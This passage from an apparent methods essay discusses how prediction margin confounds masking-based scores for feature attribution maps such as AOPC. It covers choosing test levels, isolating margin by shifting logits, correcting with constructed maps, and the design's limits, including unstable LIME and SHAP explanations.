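Scores may not be comparable between inputs even when the input column is zero. Subtracting the reversed order's score makes each input's scores average zero over all six orders, so the input effect must be zero. The perfect map still scores 0.161 on the near input and 0.087 on the far one, and that difference appears in the interaction column. Both columns therefore need to be small for scores to be comparable. Only logits meet this condition here, because the classifier is additive.

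### Choosing the levels

The shares depend on which maps and inputs the tester includes. Raw AOPC's quality share is 9.7 percent with only the best and worst orders but 4.8 percent with all six, because the intermediate orders differ less from one another. A study should therefore report the effects in the metric's units as well as the shares.

The choice of margins matters even more. If the far input had a margin of 3 instead of 6, the two inputs would have almost identical average scores, 0.603 each, and the input's share would be close to zero, because the scores peak between the two margins. A study that uses only two margin groups or computes a single correlation between margin and score could miss the effect entirely. The peak might also partly explain why the correlations in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* differ in sign.

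Grouping real inputs by margin also brings in other differences, because confident images may be less cluttered or contain more evidence. In a two-class classifier, the tester can isolate the margin by running the masking test once, storing the logits, adding a constant to all of them, and recalculating the probabilities. Adding −5 to the far input's logits gives the near input's logits. The image, the map and the artifacts stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the margin. Comparing this change with the differences between the real groups would show how much of the input effect has other causes.

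### Limits of the design

The hardest problem is that attribution methods may actually work less well near the decision boundary. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (2022) argues that explanations are less certain where the boundary is complex. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) gives a simple example in which one class lies between two regions of another. LIME's scores were stable for a point well inside a class, but for points near a boundary they changed considerably with the size of the neighbourhood LIME examined. Explanations of confident predictions can also be unstable. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found that repeated runs on such predictions sometimes produced feature rankings that differed about as much as random rankings would, possibly because the attribution scores were all small and close together.

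If quality varies with the margin, adjusting for the margin can erase a true difference. Suppose an attribution method gives the best order on the far input and the worst on the near one. Its raw scores are 0.270 and 0.522, which makes the worse map look better. Subtracting the method's own average at each margin would leave zero for both and hide the difference in quality. Subtracting the constructed maps' average scores, 0.226 for the far input and 0.603 for the near one, gives about 0.04 and −0.08, which correctly ranks the far map first. Researchers therefore have to compute the correction from maps whose quality they control, not from the scores of the method being judged.

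This works only if each level represents the same explanation quality in every margin group. In a trained network, the starting map may already be worse for borderline inputs, and adding the same amount of noise would not make the levels equal. Hand-built networks solve this problem but are less realistic, so a convincing study would use both trained and hand-built networks.

Shuffling can also degrade the explanations of some inputs more than others. If all the regions of an input contribute equally, no order is better than another, so a shuffled map is as good as the original. The researcher would then find a quality effect of zero on that input even if the metric worked correctly.

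Real attribution methods also make systematic errors, such as highlighting edges, which random shuffling does not imitate. A metric could detect every step of added noise and still give a high score to an edge detector's output, so the test maps should include such an output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* points out that measuring something reliably does not show that it is the right thing to measure. A map can rank features perfectly by their contributions and poorly by the model's sensitivity to them, so the researcher has to decide which of these the explanation should describe before calling any map correct.
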